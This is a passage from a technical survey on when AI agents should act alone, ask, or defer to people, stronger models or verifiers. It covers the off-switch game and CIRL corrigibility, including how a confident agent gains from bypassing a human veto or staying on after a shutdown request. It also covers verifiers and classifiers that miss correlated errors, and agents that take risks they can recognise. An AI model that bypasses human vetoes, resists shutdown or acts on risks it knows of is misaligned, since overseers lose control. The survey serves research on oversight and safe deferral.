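| 5 | 44% | +0.012 | 42% | −0.007 |

Across nine decision rules, those that intervened more often tended to score lower (correlation −0.77). A likely reason is that the training data cover only what happens when one turn is forced and the agent then behaves normally, not what happens when the agent is overridden repeatedly.

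It is less clear whether the controller learned which action to choose. A simple schedule that intervened about as often, always with the same kind of action, gained 0.008, which was not significantly different from SURE-Act's gain. On saved decision points from the new task families, the controller's choices were no better than always taking the best single kind of action. The reported intervals for the gains of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B also include zero once they account for differences between task families.

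The controller asked questions at only 0.36% of decision points. Liu and colleagues built 24 pairs of situations in which the same missing fact was either available in the environment or known only to the user. The controller preferred searching in both versions of every pair. Searching for a fact that only the user knows is useless, so the controller had not learned the difference between searching and asking.

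SURE-Act raised the score on the development tasks by 0.034, but it also raised the share of runs with critical errors by 2.2 percentage points. ToolSandbox gives a run with a critical error a score of 0, the same as a run that achieves nothing, so its measure sets L, the further loss from a critical error, to 0. If L is more than about 1.6 times u, the value of a completed task, SURE-Act makes the agent worse on average. For Qwen3-4B on the new families, the limit is about five times u. For the customer records, L is 40 times u, far above both limits.

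### Stated losses and measured outcomes

CATWAY is the more practical choice when nobody can safely try the alternatives, as with a robot working near people. An operator needs a loss matrix and some labelled instructions, and Derner's 432 were enough to fit the gate. But the matrix assigns the same loss to every unsafe instruction, whether it risks a scratched table or an injured person. The gate also can't choose to search, so it may ask a person for something the robot could look up.

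SURE-Act can include searching, and it can capture effects that a fixed table would miss, such as a question that delays a task without helping it. But it needs an environment that researchers can copy, a simulated user who behaves realistically and a reliable way to score every run. These conditions would be easier to meet for a test database than for live payments.

Measured outcomes can still mislead. When Liu and colleagues repeated the same measurements, the best action changed at 345 of 725 decision points. On a second benchmark, they stopped most runs early to save computation. The benchmark scored those runs 0, so handing the task over was the only action that could score above 0. The resulting controllers handed the task over at all 6,771 decision points in the test.

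Testing an agent on a copy of its environment doesn't remove the need to set L either. A company could run its agent on copies of the customer database and count how often it deletes the wrong records. That count wouldn't measure how much losing those records would harm the company, so someone would still have to choose η.

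## Deferring to a person

When an agent defers to a person, the person can be wrong too. The theory of learning to defer therefore replaces the fixed penalty for rejecting a case in Chow's rule with the person's expected loss on that case.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let e be the chance that the result is wrong after a person has decided, and c the cost of the person's time. If the person corrects mistakes instead of only blocking them, deferring is worth

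(1 − e)u − eL − c.

Acting alone is worth (1 − p)u − pL, so deferring is better than acting when

e(u + L) + c < p(u + L).

The person's chance of error must be lower than the agent's by more than c/(u + L).

Suppose a colleague can review the deletion of the old customer records. The review reduces the value by 2 and leaves a 1% chance of deleting the wrong records. Deleting with review is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 400 − 2 = 3.9, compared with −10.5 for deleting without review and 0 for abstaining. If the colleague could only block a wrong deletion, without correcting it, the value would be 3.5.

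The review is worthwhile only if e is below (u − c)/(u + L) = 8/410, or about 2%. Since the agent starts with a 5% chance of error, the colleague has to remove at least 61% of the errors. The testers in Anthropic's approval experiment would fall far short of that. If the agent can archive the records without review, which is worth 7.1, a reviewed deletion is better only if e is below about 0.2%.

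A good reviewer also lowers the maximum error probability at which the agent should act alone. With this colleague available, that threshold falls from 2.4% to 1.5%, which is the colleague's 1% error rate plus 2/410.

### Keeping a case the agent is unsure of

The agent's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which cases it should defer, because the person is more likely to err on some cases than on others. Suppose an agent pays refunds, with u = L = 10, and can defer to a clerk at a cost of 1. Half the refunds are for domestic orders and half are for foreign orders, whose tax rules confuse the clerk more than the agent.

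| | Domestic orders | Foreign orders |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's chance of error | 10% | 20% |
| Clerk's chance of error | 2% | 30% |
| Value if the agent acts | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Value if the agent defers | 8.6 | 3.0 |

The agent should defer the domestic orders and keep the foreign ones, even though it is less sure of the foreign ones. This is worth an average of 7.3 per refund, compared with 7.0 for never deferring and 5.5 for deferring the foreign orders instead.

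*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma. The model may be poor at recognising melanomas without pigment, but it should still make the prediction if the doctor is even worse at recognising them.

Their method, which they named learning to defer, trains a model on the errors of the whole system. The loss for each case is the model's own if it makes the prediction, or the decision-maker's plus an optional fixed penalty if it defers. They proved that when the decision-maker has the same loss α on every case, learning to defer is equivalent to ordinary learning with a reject option, with α added to the penalty for rejecting.

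The experiments used simulated decision-makers and two datasets, one about whether criminal defendants reoffended and one about patients' health. In one test, the researchers reversed 30% of the decision-maker's answers for younger defendants, which made it less accurate overall than the model. The model learned to defer more often on older defendants, for whom the decision-maker was reliable. At every rate of deferral, the system was more accurate than one trained with an ordinary reject option, and the best versions outperformed both the model and the decision-maker alone.

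This model needed the details of each case as input. A simpler version, which set thresholds on a trained model's score, could not adapt to the unreliable decision-maker because the score did not indicate the defendant's age.

The simulated decision-maker had an unrealistic advantage on the defendants because its extra information was whether each person later reoffended violently. For those who did, this gave away the answer. The experiment shows that a model can learn where someone else is reliable, but it doesn't show how much a real judge would add.

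### Training the predictor and the deferral rule together

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) derived the best rule for deferring when all errors are equally bad. The model should defer when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. If there is a penalty for asking the expert, it is subtracted from the expert's chance of being right before the two are compared.

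Training a network to follow this rule is difficult because a network learns through small adjustments, and the number of mistakes changes in jumps. Mozannar and Sontag therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. They treat "defer" as one more answer the network can give. If s(y) is the share of probability the network puts on the correct answer and s(defer) the share it puts on deferring, the loss on a training example is

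−log s(y) − [1 if the expert was right, otherwise 0] × log s(defer).

Every example rewards the network for putting probability on the correct answer. Examples that the expert got right also reward it for putting probability on deferring.

Let m be the expert's chance of being right on a given kind of case, and h the chance that a particular answer is correct. The loss is lowest when that answer's share is h/(1 + m) and the share for deferring is m/(1 + m). Since the denominators are the same, the option most likely to be right gets the largest share. For foreign refunds, the agent's answer gets 0.8/1.7 = 47% and deferring gets 0.7/1.7 = 41%, so the agent answers. For domestic refunds, its answer gets 45% and deferring gets 49%, so it defers.

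The surrogate loss is consistent, meaning that whatever minimises it also follows the best rule. This guarantee assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to represent any rule. It also covers only the number of errors, so a wrong search and a wrong deletion count the same. A more general version of the loss takes a separate penalty for each option, which lets a developer include L and c.

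An alternative is to train a predictor in the usual way, train a second model to estimate when the expert is right, and use whichever looks more reliable. This is also consistent, but the predictor is trained partly on cases that the expert will handle anyway. In an illustration by Mozannar and Sontag, the expert is always right about a majority group that a simple model cannot learn to predict. A model trained on everyone does badly on both groups, while one trained jointly with the deferral rule can specialise in the minority.

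In 200 similar simulated datasets, joint training was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training, but only with an adjustment that made the predictor ignore examples the expert got right. Without it, joint training did no better, because the simple model was still fitted to everyone.

The gains on real images were smaller. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the simulated expert was perfect on some categories and guessed on the rest. Joint training was about one percentage point more accurate than separate training on average, though the gap grew to almost eight points with only 2,000 training images. A model trained with a ten-category version of the loss used by Madras and colleagues learned never to defer.

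Another test drew the expert's answers from labels that real people had given to the same photographs:

| System | Accuracy | Share deferred |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 95.2% | 100% |
| Separate training | 95.1% | 21% |
| Joint training | 96.3% | 48% |

Joint training avoided one error for about every 23 extra requests to the expert. This is worthwhile only if u + L is more than about 23 times c. For the customer records, u + L is 205 times c, but for many small tasks it would be far less.

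Deferral can also make a system less fair than either of its parts. In a test on detecting offensive tweets, the classifier's false-alarm rate differed by 0.226 between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The simulated expert's rate differed by 0.03. Combining the two through separate training raised the difference to 0.449.

### Several experts and training in two stages

When several people are available, the agent should choose the one with the lowest e(u + L) + c. Suppose a database administrator could review the deletion with c = 4 and a 0.2% chance of error. The deletion would then be worth 5.2, compared with 3.9 if the agent deferred to the colleague, whose c is lower. If a wrong deletion lost only 90, the colleague would be the better choice, because the deletion would be worth 7.0 with the colleague and 5.8 with the administrator.

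*Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces how researchers extended the loss from one expert to several. It also points out that minimising the early losses may not find a predictor and deferral rule that together make no errors, even when the available models include such a pair. A stronger guarantee, called realizable consistency, rules out this failure. It matters when a model is too simple to represent every possible rule, as in the example with two groups.

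In some of this later work, developers train in two stages, freezing the predictor before they train the deferral rule. This suits a company that rents a language model and can't retrain it. The company loses the benefit of a predictor that specialises, but the deferral rule can still learn which cases each reviewer handles well.

### The off-switch game

Learning to defer assumes that developers decide how the system will work. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied whether an agent that already tries to maximise a person's utility has a reason to let that person stop it. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to let it proceed or switch it off. Only the person knows what the action is worth to them.

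If the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the agent's other options. For a tool call worth u or −L, the gain over the best of those options is

min{(1 − p)u, pL}.

If the agent would otherwise have acted, the veto saves it pL. If it would otherwise have abstained, approval gains it (1 − p)u. For the deletion, a perfect veto is worth 9.5, the smaller of 9.5 and 20. The gain is positive whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, and zero when the agent is certain. This gain is again the value of information, where the information is the person's decision.

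Human error weakens the result. Let f be the chance that the person vetoes a correct call, and g the chance that they approve a wrong one. An agent that would otherwise act gains from waiting only if

(1 − g)pL > f(1 − p)u.

Suppose the person approves 20% of wrong deletions. At p = 1%, waiting is better as long as the person vetoes fewer than about 32% of correct deletions. At p = 0.1%, the limit is about 3%. The more confident the agent is, the fewer mistaken vetoes are needed to make bypassing the person look better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

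They also derived a formula for people who make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the agent's belief about the action's value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here π′ is how quickly the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and C is the event that the person overrules the agent's best guess. A veto is therefore most useful when the agent is very uncertain and the person's decisions closely track the action's value. If approval does not depend on value, the first term is zero and waiting can only do harm.

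This model of human error underestimates how often tired reviewers approve harmful actions. In the model, a person approves a harmful action less than half the time, and the chance falls towards zero as the harm grows. But Anthropic's testers approved most of the clearly dangerous commands they saw.

The agent's confidence can also be mistaken. An agent that estimates p at 0.1% when it is really 5% will have little incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that overconfident agents are hard to correct. Making an agent less certain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to wait but also makes it less useful.

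The original game assumes a single round and no penalty for taking up the person's attention. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, a post about agents that learn what a person wants and accept correction, examines both assumptions. If each request carries a penalty c, waiting is worthwhile only when min{(1 − p)u, pL} exceeds c. This gives the same two thresholds as in the example of asking a colleague whether the company still needs the records. If more rounds follow, an agent told to shut down may gain by staying on to propose something else. In the post's example, letting the person answer "wait" as well as "shut down" removes that incentive.

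### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

A veto is also less valuable if the person lacks information that the agent has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, illustrate this with an agent that has code for deleting files. The code suits either an old or a new operating system. The agent knows which kind of code it has, and the user knows which system the computer runs. Every combination is equally likely:

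| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always waits, the user does best to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the agent runs old code without asking and waits only when it has new code. This is optimal even though the user is perfectly rational. But if the agent could tell the user in its request whether the code was old or new, the user could approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. An approval request should therefore include whatever the agent knows that bears on the decision.

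Sometimes an agent's request for approval must itself serve as the warning. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a warehouse robot whose sensors detect a broken shelf bracket. Taking an item from the shelf is worth −840 if the bracket is broken and 430 if it is sound. The operator can't see the bracket and thinks there is a 30% chance that the action is dangerous. The operator would approve, because by that estimate the action has an expected value of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects approval has no reason to ask before taking the item, and the shelf collapses.

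If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a danger, the operator will stop it. Asking is then worthwhile as long as there is at least a 12% chance (100/840) that the operator minds this kind of harm. If an agent requests approval for everything, the operator can no longer tell from a request whether the action is dangerous or routine. Tong's robot can't abstain. A robot that could might leave the item on the shelf, at the risk of disappointing an operator who would have accepted the damage.

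### Several requests for one person

The downside of asking also depends on who else is waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. Each agent lacks a fact it needs and can search old records for it, ask the person, or work on other parts of its task. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period.

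In one example, the person is always available and three agents have finished all their other work. Delaying task A costs 4 per period, and there is a 75% chance that the records contain the missing fact. Delaying task B costs 1 per period, and the chance that the records contain its missing fact is 10%. Delaying task C costs 0.5 per period, and only the person knows the answer. The table gives the expected total cost, depending on which agent's question the person answers first.

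| Tasks waiting | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.100 | 6.135 | – |
| A, B and C | 7.650 | 7.360 | 7.860 |

With only tasks A and B, the person should answer A, the urgent one, first. Once C is added, the person should answer B before A. Answering A first would now probably leave two agents waiting, whereas the agent working on A has a good chance of finding the answer itself while the person deals with B. No score based on each request alone can give the right order in both cases.

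The paper's solution, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, calculates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other and adds up these amounts. If two agents can only wait for an answer, the penalty for sharing the person is the smaller of their two delay penalties divided by the probability that the person is available. With delay penalties of 4 and 1 and a person who is available half the time, the penalty for sharing is 1/0.5 = 2.

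A sharing cost like this changes the decision about the customer records. Suppose the deletion is at least as urgent as one other request in the queue, and the cost of sharing is 2. The total cost of review rises from 2 to 4, the value of a reviewed deletion falls from 3.9 to 1.9, and the threshold for acting alone rises from 1.5% to 2.0%. With two such requests waiting, the value of a reviewed deletion falls to −0.1, so the agent should abstain or archive the records.

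The same effect appeared in a test where four language-model agents chose suppliers. The person was available a quarter of the time, and searching was expensive. Agents that considered only their own tasks never searched, so all four asked the person. The coordinated agents averaged 3.6 searches and 3.0 questions, which reduced the average cost by 11%. That figure is very uncertain because there were only ten trials, but the underlying model predicts a similar saving of 9%. When the person was always available and searching was expensive, coordination saved nothing.

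Ignoring the queue is a minor mistake when the queue is short. In simulations, coordination saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48, compared with a policy that treated each task separately.

The number of questions is also a poor measure of how well agents use a person's time. An agent with other work to do can be right to ask sooner, because it loses less by waiting for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, having one unit of other work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%.

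Wang, Liu and Wang assume that every answer is correct and that answering always takes one period. But if a long queue makes the person less careful, e rises along with c.

### Human intervention at Alibaba

Most experiments on deferral simulate the person. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead reports a field experiment with 647 customer service workers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform. In August 2024, 302 randomly chosen workers began supervising an AI agent that handled standard requests, while still handling other chats themselves. The remaining 345 handled every chat without the agent.

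In the standard chats, the agent reduced the average duration by 16.8% but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within seven days did not change significantly.

A worker could take over from the agent at any time. An algorithm also escalated chats when the request was beyond the agent's abilities (a technical escalation) or when the customer seemed frustrated (an emotional one). The researchers compared each type with similar chats that people had handled from the start:

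| How the chat proceeded | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% | −3.2 points | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −64.6% | No significant change | −0.86 |

Repeat contacts are in percentage points, and the fall when workers stepped in is only weakly significant.

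Deferring technical problems took extra time but preserved quality, while deferring worked badly once customers were frustrated. Workers then replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and tried less hard to find a solution, though they showed about as much empathy as in other escalated chats. These escalations also tended to come late in the conversation, and Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that workers gave up on chats that seemed impossible to save.

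The comparison by type is weaker evidence than the overall result because the study randomized which workers supervised the agent, but not which customers became frustrated. The matched chats were similar in topic, customer and worker, yet some of the frustrated customers might have given a person a low rating too. Pay may also have affected effort, since workers could earn a quality bonus on chats they handled themselves but were paid for the agent's chats only by number. This difference in pay doesn't explain why workers tried less hard in emotional escalations than in technical ones.

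If the paper's interpretation is right, e rises while the agent continues with a case it is handling badly, rather than being a fixed property of the reviewer. An agent that waits until its own p crosses a threshold may then hand over a case that the person can no longer save, so it should compare deferring now with deferring later, as well as with acting alone.

Much of the fall in ratings came from chats that no person took over, about two-thirds if customers in every group were equally likely to leave a rating. Those customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem, so a company would have to count ratings as well as repeat contacts to see a reason to defer more of these chats to a person.

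Supervising the agent also affected the 94% of chats that the agent took no part in. Workers with the agent finished these chats 1.8% faster and received ratings 0.09 points higher. The study attributes this to workers having more attention for these chats. Across all chats, average duration fell by 3.2% and ratings did not change significantly.

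## Handing a decision to a stronger model or a verifier

A stronger model can check far more tool calls than a person can, without errors from fatigue. The rule for deferring is the same as with a person. The agent should hand over the decision when its own chance of error exceeds the reviewer's by more than c/(u + L). But language models tend to fail on the same cases, so a second model may be least reliable on the calls where the agent most needs help.

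### Handing over partway through a task

Most systems that pair a small model with a stronger one choose between them before the work starts or after the smaller model has finished. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a smaller model that can hand over while it is still working. At each step, the system estimates b, the chance that the smaller model's finished answer will be correct (1 − p in the notation used here). It bases this estimate on signals such as how evenly the model spreads probability over possible next tokens. It uses Bayes' rule to update the estimate as new signals arrive, so Shaikh calls the method Bayesian self-escalation.

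Let q be the stronger model's accuracy, γ the cost of handing over and R the remaining computing cost if the smaller model finishes the task. Shaikh counts a correct answer as 0 and a wrong one as a loss of L, which amounts to setting u = 0. The expected costs are then:

- Handing over: γ + (1 − q)L
- Finishing alone: R + (1 − b)L

Handing over is cheaper when γ + (1 − q)L < R + (1 − b)L. Dividing by L and solving for b gives

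b < q − γ/L + R/L.

Suppose the stronger model succeeds 90% of the time (q = 0.9), handing over adds a loss of 1 (γ = 1), and an error adds a loss of 20 (L = 20). With almost no work left, the smaller model should finish alone only if its chance of success is above 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85. This means its chance of error, p, must be below 15%, which is the stronger model's 10% plus 1/20. A model with an 80% chance of success should hand over, because its expected loss is 4 if it finishes and 3 if it hands over. If finishing would take computing worth 0.4, the success threshold rises to 0.87.

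The formula doesn't include the option to abstain. If a stronger model is right 90% of the time, deleting the customer records would be worth 9 − 40 = −31, so neither model should delete them.

### Why waiting can beat the simple threshold

The formula compares handing over now with finishing the task, but the model can also work a little longer and then decide. Suppose b is 0.8, and the next few steps will raise it to 0.95 with probability 2/3 or lower it to 0.5 with probability 1/3. The expected value of b is still 0.8. But if b rises, the model can finish with an expected loss of 1, and if b falls, it can hand over with a loss of 3. The expected loss is then 1.67, compared with 3 for handing over at once. The difference of 1.33 is the value of the information the model gets from its own progress, so working longer is better if the extra steps themselves add a loss of less than 1.33.

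Shaikh proves that the best policy is still to compare b with a threshold, but the threshold changes from step to step. A program can compute all the thresholds in advance by working backwards from the last step, where nothing more can be learned and the threshold is q − γ/L. Earlier thresholds are lower when steps are informative and use few resources, and higher when the remaining work uses many.

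In a simulation with 40-step tasks, the smaller model could solve 60% of tasks and the stronger one 90%. A wrong answer cost 1, a handover 0.15 and each step 0.002. The simple formula started with a threshold of 0.83, well above the initial 60%, so it handed over 62% of tasks after one step. The best thresholds stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, when they rose to 0.75. In the table, total cost is the computing cost plus the share of wrong answers.

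| Policy | Accuracy | Computing cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model alone | 60.1% | 0.080 | 0.479 |
| Stronger model alone | 90.1% | 0.150 | 0.249 |
| Simple formula | 93.4% | 0.129 | 0.195 |
| Decide after finishing, tuned | 95.9% | 0.140 | 0.181 |
| One constant threshold, tuned | 95.8% | 0.111 | 0.153 |
| Best changing thresholds | 96.0% | 0.111 | 0.151 |

A constant threshold did almost as well as the best changing thresholds, so a developer with data for tuning may not need the backward calculation. Several policies also outperformed the stronger model, but Shaikh gives this result no weight because it follows from the assumption that the stronger model is equally accurate on every task.

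Errors in estimating b matter more than the choice of policy. With the simple threshold, an error changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the true b and the estimate. The extra loss is then L times the distance from the true b to the threshold, which is at most L times the error in the estimate. With L = 20, an average error of five percentage points can therefore add as much as 1 to the loss per task, the same as a handover.

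The most damaging errors come from tasks that the smaller model fails but that look like successes. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. Handovers also fell, from 47% of tasks to 37%, although just as many tasks needed handing over as before.

### The test with two Qwen models

Shaikh then tried the method on 257 short programming tasks, with Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B as the smaller model and the 7B version as the stronger one. Alone, the smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks and the stronger one solved 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the pair solved 74.7%. The smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer.

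Because the smaller model abandoned many answers early, the pair generated 2% fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone. A system that let the smaller model finish every answer before deciding whether to hand over needed 41% more tokens than the smaller model alone to solve 75.0% of the problems. These counts treat tokens from the two models equally, but a token from the 7B model takes several times as much computing as one from the 1.5B model, so the handovers still required extra computing. The test also used a constant threshold, so only the simulation supports changing thresholds.

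The results contradict the assumption of a constant q. The 7B model solved 96% of the tasks that the 1.5B model solved but only 56% of those it failed. Both models failed 43 tasks, compared with about 18 expected if their errors were independent. With γ = 1 and L = 20, handing over a task that the smaller model would fail therefore reduces the loss by about 10 on average, rather than the 15 expected from a constant accuracy of 81%.

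### When the smaller model's confidence is enough

In *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023) studied how much it matters that q varies in cascades, where a smaller model handles each case first and passes it to a stronger one if its confidence is too low. The best rule is the same as for deferring to a human expert, so it depends on both models' chances of being right. But most cascades use only the smaller model's confidence, because running the stronger model to decide whether to run it would defeat the purpose.

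Confidence alone provably gives the same trade-off between accuracy and calls as the best rule if it ranks cases correctly. This requires that the less likely the smaller model is to be right, the more the stronger model improves on it. A constant q guarantees this condition but isn't necessary for it. The two Qwen models may well satisfy the condition, since the 7B model helped far more on tasks that the 1.5B model failed.

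Jitkrittum and colleagues showed three ways for confidence to fail, using image classifiers:

- **A specialist.** They paired a small general classifier with a larger one trained mostly on dogs. Confidence-based deferral sent the larger model unclear pictures of all kinds, including many that it was worse at recognising.
- **Noisy labels.** Some training pictures had random labels, so neither model could learn those categories. The smaller model had low confidence in them and paid for second opinions that were no better.
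- **A change in the mix of cases.** Both models had seen few examples of some categories that were common in the test. The larger model coped better with them, but the smaller model's confidence didn't reveal this.

Their remedy is a small network that predicts, from the smaller model's output, where the stronger model would do better. It learns this from past cases with known answers and doesn't need to run the stronger model on new ones. It gave better results than deferring based on confidence in all three situations, but helped little when the stronger model was a good generalist. In one test it overfitted, doing well on its training cases and badly on new ones.

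As with the noisy labels, handing the request to clear "old" records to a stronger model wouldn't help, because that model has no more information about what the user meant. The agent should ask the user instead.

### ReDAct, which defers one step at a time

An agent can also hand over a single step and then let the smaller model continue. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built a system that does this in three stages:

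1. The smaller model reasons about the situation and then proposes an action.
2. The system calculates the model's uncertainty from the probabilities of the tokens in the action. The best measure was perplexity, which is high when the average token was improbable.
3. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the stronger model reasons from scratch and its action replaces the proposed one.

They measured uncertainty on the action because it identified bad steps better than uncertainty on the reasoning (an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.62). To set the threshold, they ran the smaller model on 100 practice tasks and picked the value that would have led to about five calls to the stronger model per task. The threshold is therefore based on a call budget, not on u, L or the stronger model's accuracy.

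The main test used 400 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores:

| System | Tasks completed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-80B alone | 68.3% | $9.22 |
| Qwen3-80B, random steps deferred to GPT-5.2 | 77.0% | $14.15 |
| ReDAct, with the same two models | 80.8% | $16.25 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 78.3% | $45.21 |

ReDAct made 15% as many calls to GPT-5.2 as running GPT-5.2 alone. It completed 50 more tasks than Qwen3-80B alone for about $7, or 14 cents each. GPT-5.2 alone completed 40 more than Qwen3-80B for about $36, or 90 cents each. ReDAct's small lead over GPT-5.2 could be chance.

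Random deferral achieved about 70% of ReDAct's gain with a similar number of calls, so most of the benefit came from calling the stronger model rather than from choosing when to call it. Random deferral also achieved most of the gain in MiniGrid, a set of navigation puzzles, where Qwen3-80B solved 85.5% alone, 93.0% with random deferral and 95.0% with ReDAct. GPT-5.2 alone solved 99.0%, so deferral didn't always match the stronger model.

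In ALFWorld, the smaller model deferred more often at later steps. Piatrashyn and colleagues attribute this to its uncertainty growing as it went further off course. This resembles the customer service chats that reached a worker too late. ReDAct applies the same threshold to opening a drawer as to an action that ruins the task.

### A verifier as an imperfect test

A verifier only passes or blocks the proposed call, so it works like a medical test with two error rates. Let s be the share of wrong calls it catches and f the share of correct calls it blocks. If the agent abstains whenever the verifier blocks a call, the plan is worth

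(1 − p)(1 − f)u − p(1 − s)L − c,

where c is the cost of running the verifier. Among the calls that pass, the chance of error is

p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

For the deletion of the customer records, u = 10, L = 400 and p = 5%. The table shows what happens to 10,000 such requests when they go through a verifier that blocks 5% of correct calls.

| | No verifier | Catches 80% of errors | Catches 40% of errors |
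|---|---|---|---|
| Correct deletions that run | 9,500 | 9,025 | 9,025 |
| Wrong deletions that run | 500 | 100 | 300 |
| Error among deletions that run | 5.0% | 1.1% | 3.2% |
| Value per request, before c | −10.5 | 5.0 | −3.0 |

With the better verifier, the chance of error falls below the 2.4% threshold and deletion becomes worthwhile. If the verifier tends to make the same mistakes as the agent and catches only 40% of the agent's errors, the chance of error stays above the threshold, so the agent should abstain even when the verifier approves the call. The verifier must catch about 55% of the agent's errors for deletion to break even.

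With the error rates of Claude Code's classifier (17% missed, 0.4% wrongly blocked), deletion would be worth about 6.1, still less than the 7.1 for archiving the records without a verifier.

The verifier that catches 80% of errors blocks 875 of the 10,000 deletions, and 475 of those are correct. Instead of dropping the blocked deletions, the agent could send all 875 to the colleague from the earlier example, whose review costs 2 and leaves a 1% chance of error. If the colleague were as accurate on these harder cases, the value per request would rise from 5.0 to about 5.4, compared with 3.9 when the colleague reviews every deletion.

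### Errors that models share

A second verifier helps only if it catches errors that the first one misses. Suppose each verifier catches 80% of errors and both block correct calls at the same rate. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of errors get past both, and deletion is worth 7.8, more than archiving. If both miss exactly the same errors but block different correct calls, deletion is worth 4.6, less than with a single verifier.

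Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for cases in between. If the two verifiers miss shares m₁ and m₂ of errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)].

If two verifiers have miss rates of 10% and 5%, their joint miss rate is 0.5% if the misses are independent and 5% if they overlap as much as possible. For the two verifiers above, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the joint miss rate from 4% to 8%. Deletion is then worth about 7.0, slightly less than archiving.

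A correlation of 0.25 is realistic. Gorbett and colleagues found this average across pairs of models that judged whether fixed claims were true, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes. They also tested whether combining models from different families helps, using classifiers that read each model's verdict from its internal states. Mixing families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn more from measuring a particular pair than from checking who made the models.

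A more capable verifier makes fewer errors, but those errors may overlap more with the agent's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more correlated when the models are accurate, or when they share a developer or base architecture.

Even a model with a different design may make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared language models with two "decision models", which output a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All graded the same essays, chatbot replies and other texts against written criteria. Where a decision model called Jev made its most confident errors, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors were independent. Some of these may not be clear errors, because human raters disagreed on most of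 the cases that several of them had rated.

A cascade never passes on cases in which the first model has high confidence. When Rao and Callison-Burch put a decision model first and a cheaper-tier language model second, accuracy rose by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single model, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. But on most datasets, a cascade could match the best language model for less than half its cost. A cascade of similar models is therefore better for saving money than for preventing errors.

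*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models correct errors in their own output less often than the same errors in text from elsewhere. The average shortfall, which it calls a blind spot, was 64.5%. Making the model continue with a phrase that signals a correction reduced the blind spot by 89%. A verifier that uses the agent's own model should therefore probably see the proposed call in a fresh conversation, as someone else's work.

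### Agents that recognise a risk and take it anyway

Sometimes the agent's model can identify the danger perfectly well when asked. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* took 328 simulated runs in which agents had done something risky, such as deleting files without checking whether they mattered. It then tested nine models in three ways:

| Test | Average pass rate |
|---|---|
| Judge a short description of the risky action | Over 98% |
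| Judge the full record of the run | 78.2% |
| Continue the task from just before the risky action, without taking a risk | 13.3% |

GPT-4o, for example, had pass rates of 99.7%, 81.1% and 9.1% on the three tests. The 13.3% isn't an estimate of how often agents are safe in general, because the researchers selected situations where agents had already gone wrong. The other two tests contained no safe actions, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100% on both.

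The researchers used the gaps to design a verifier that ran on the same model as the agent. A separate step first rewrote the run as a short description like those in the easiest test. If the verifier objected to an action, the agent received the criticism and tried again. Across eight models, the average pass rate on the third test was 14% with no safeguard, 45% with safety instructions in the prompt and 69% with the verifier and the rewriting step. Safety instructions alone therefore produced more than half the gain. Most of the verifier's benefit came from a single round of criticism.

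The verifier's helpfulness scores were close to the safety prompt's for most models, so its safety gains didn't come simply from stopping the work. A language model assigned both the safety and helpfulness scores, and the agents used older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

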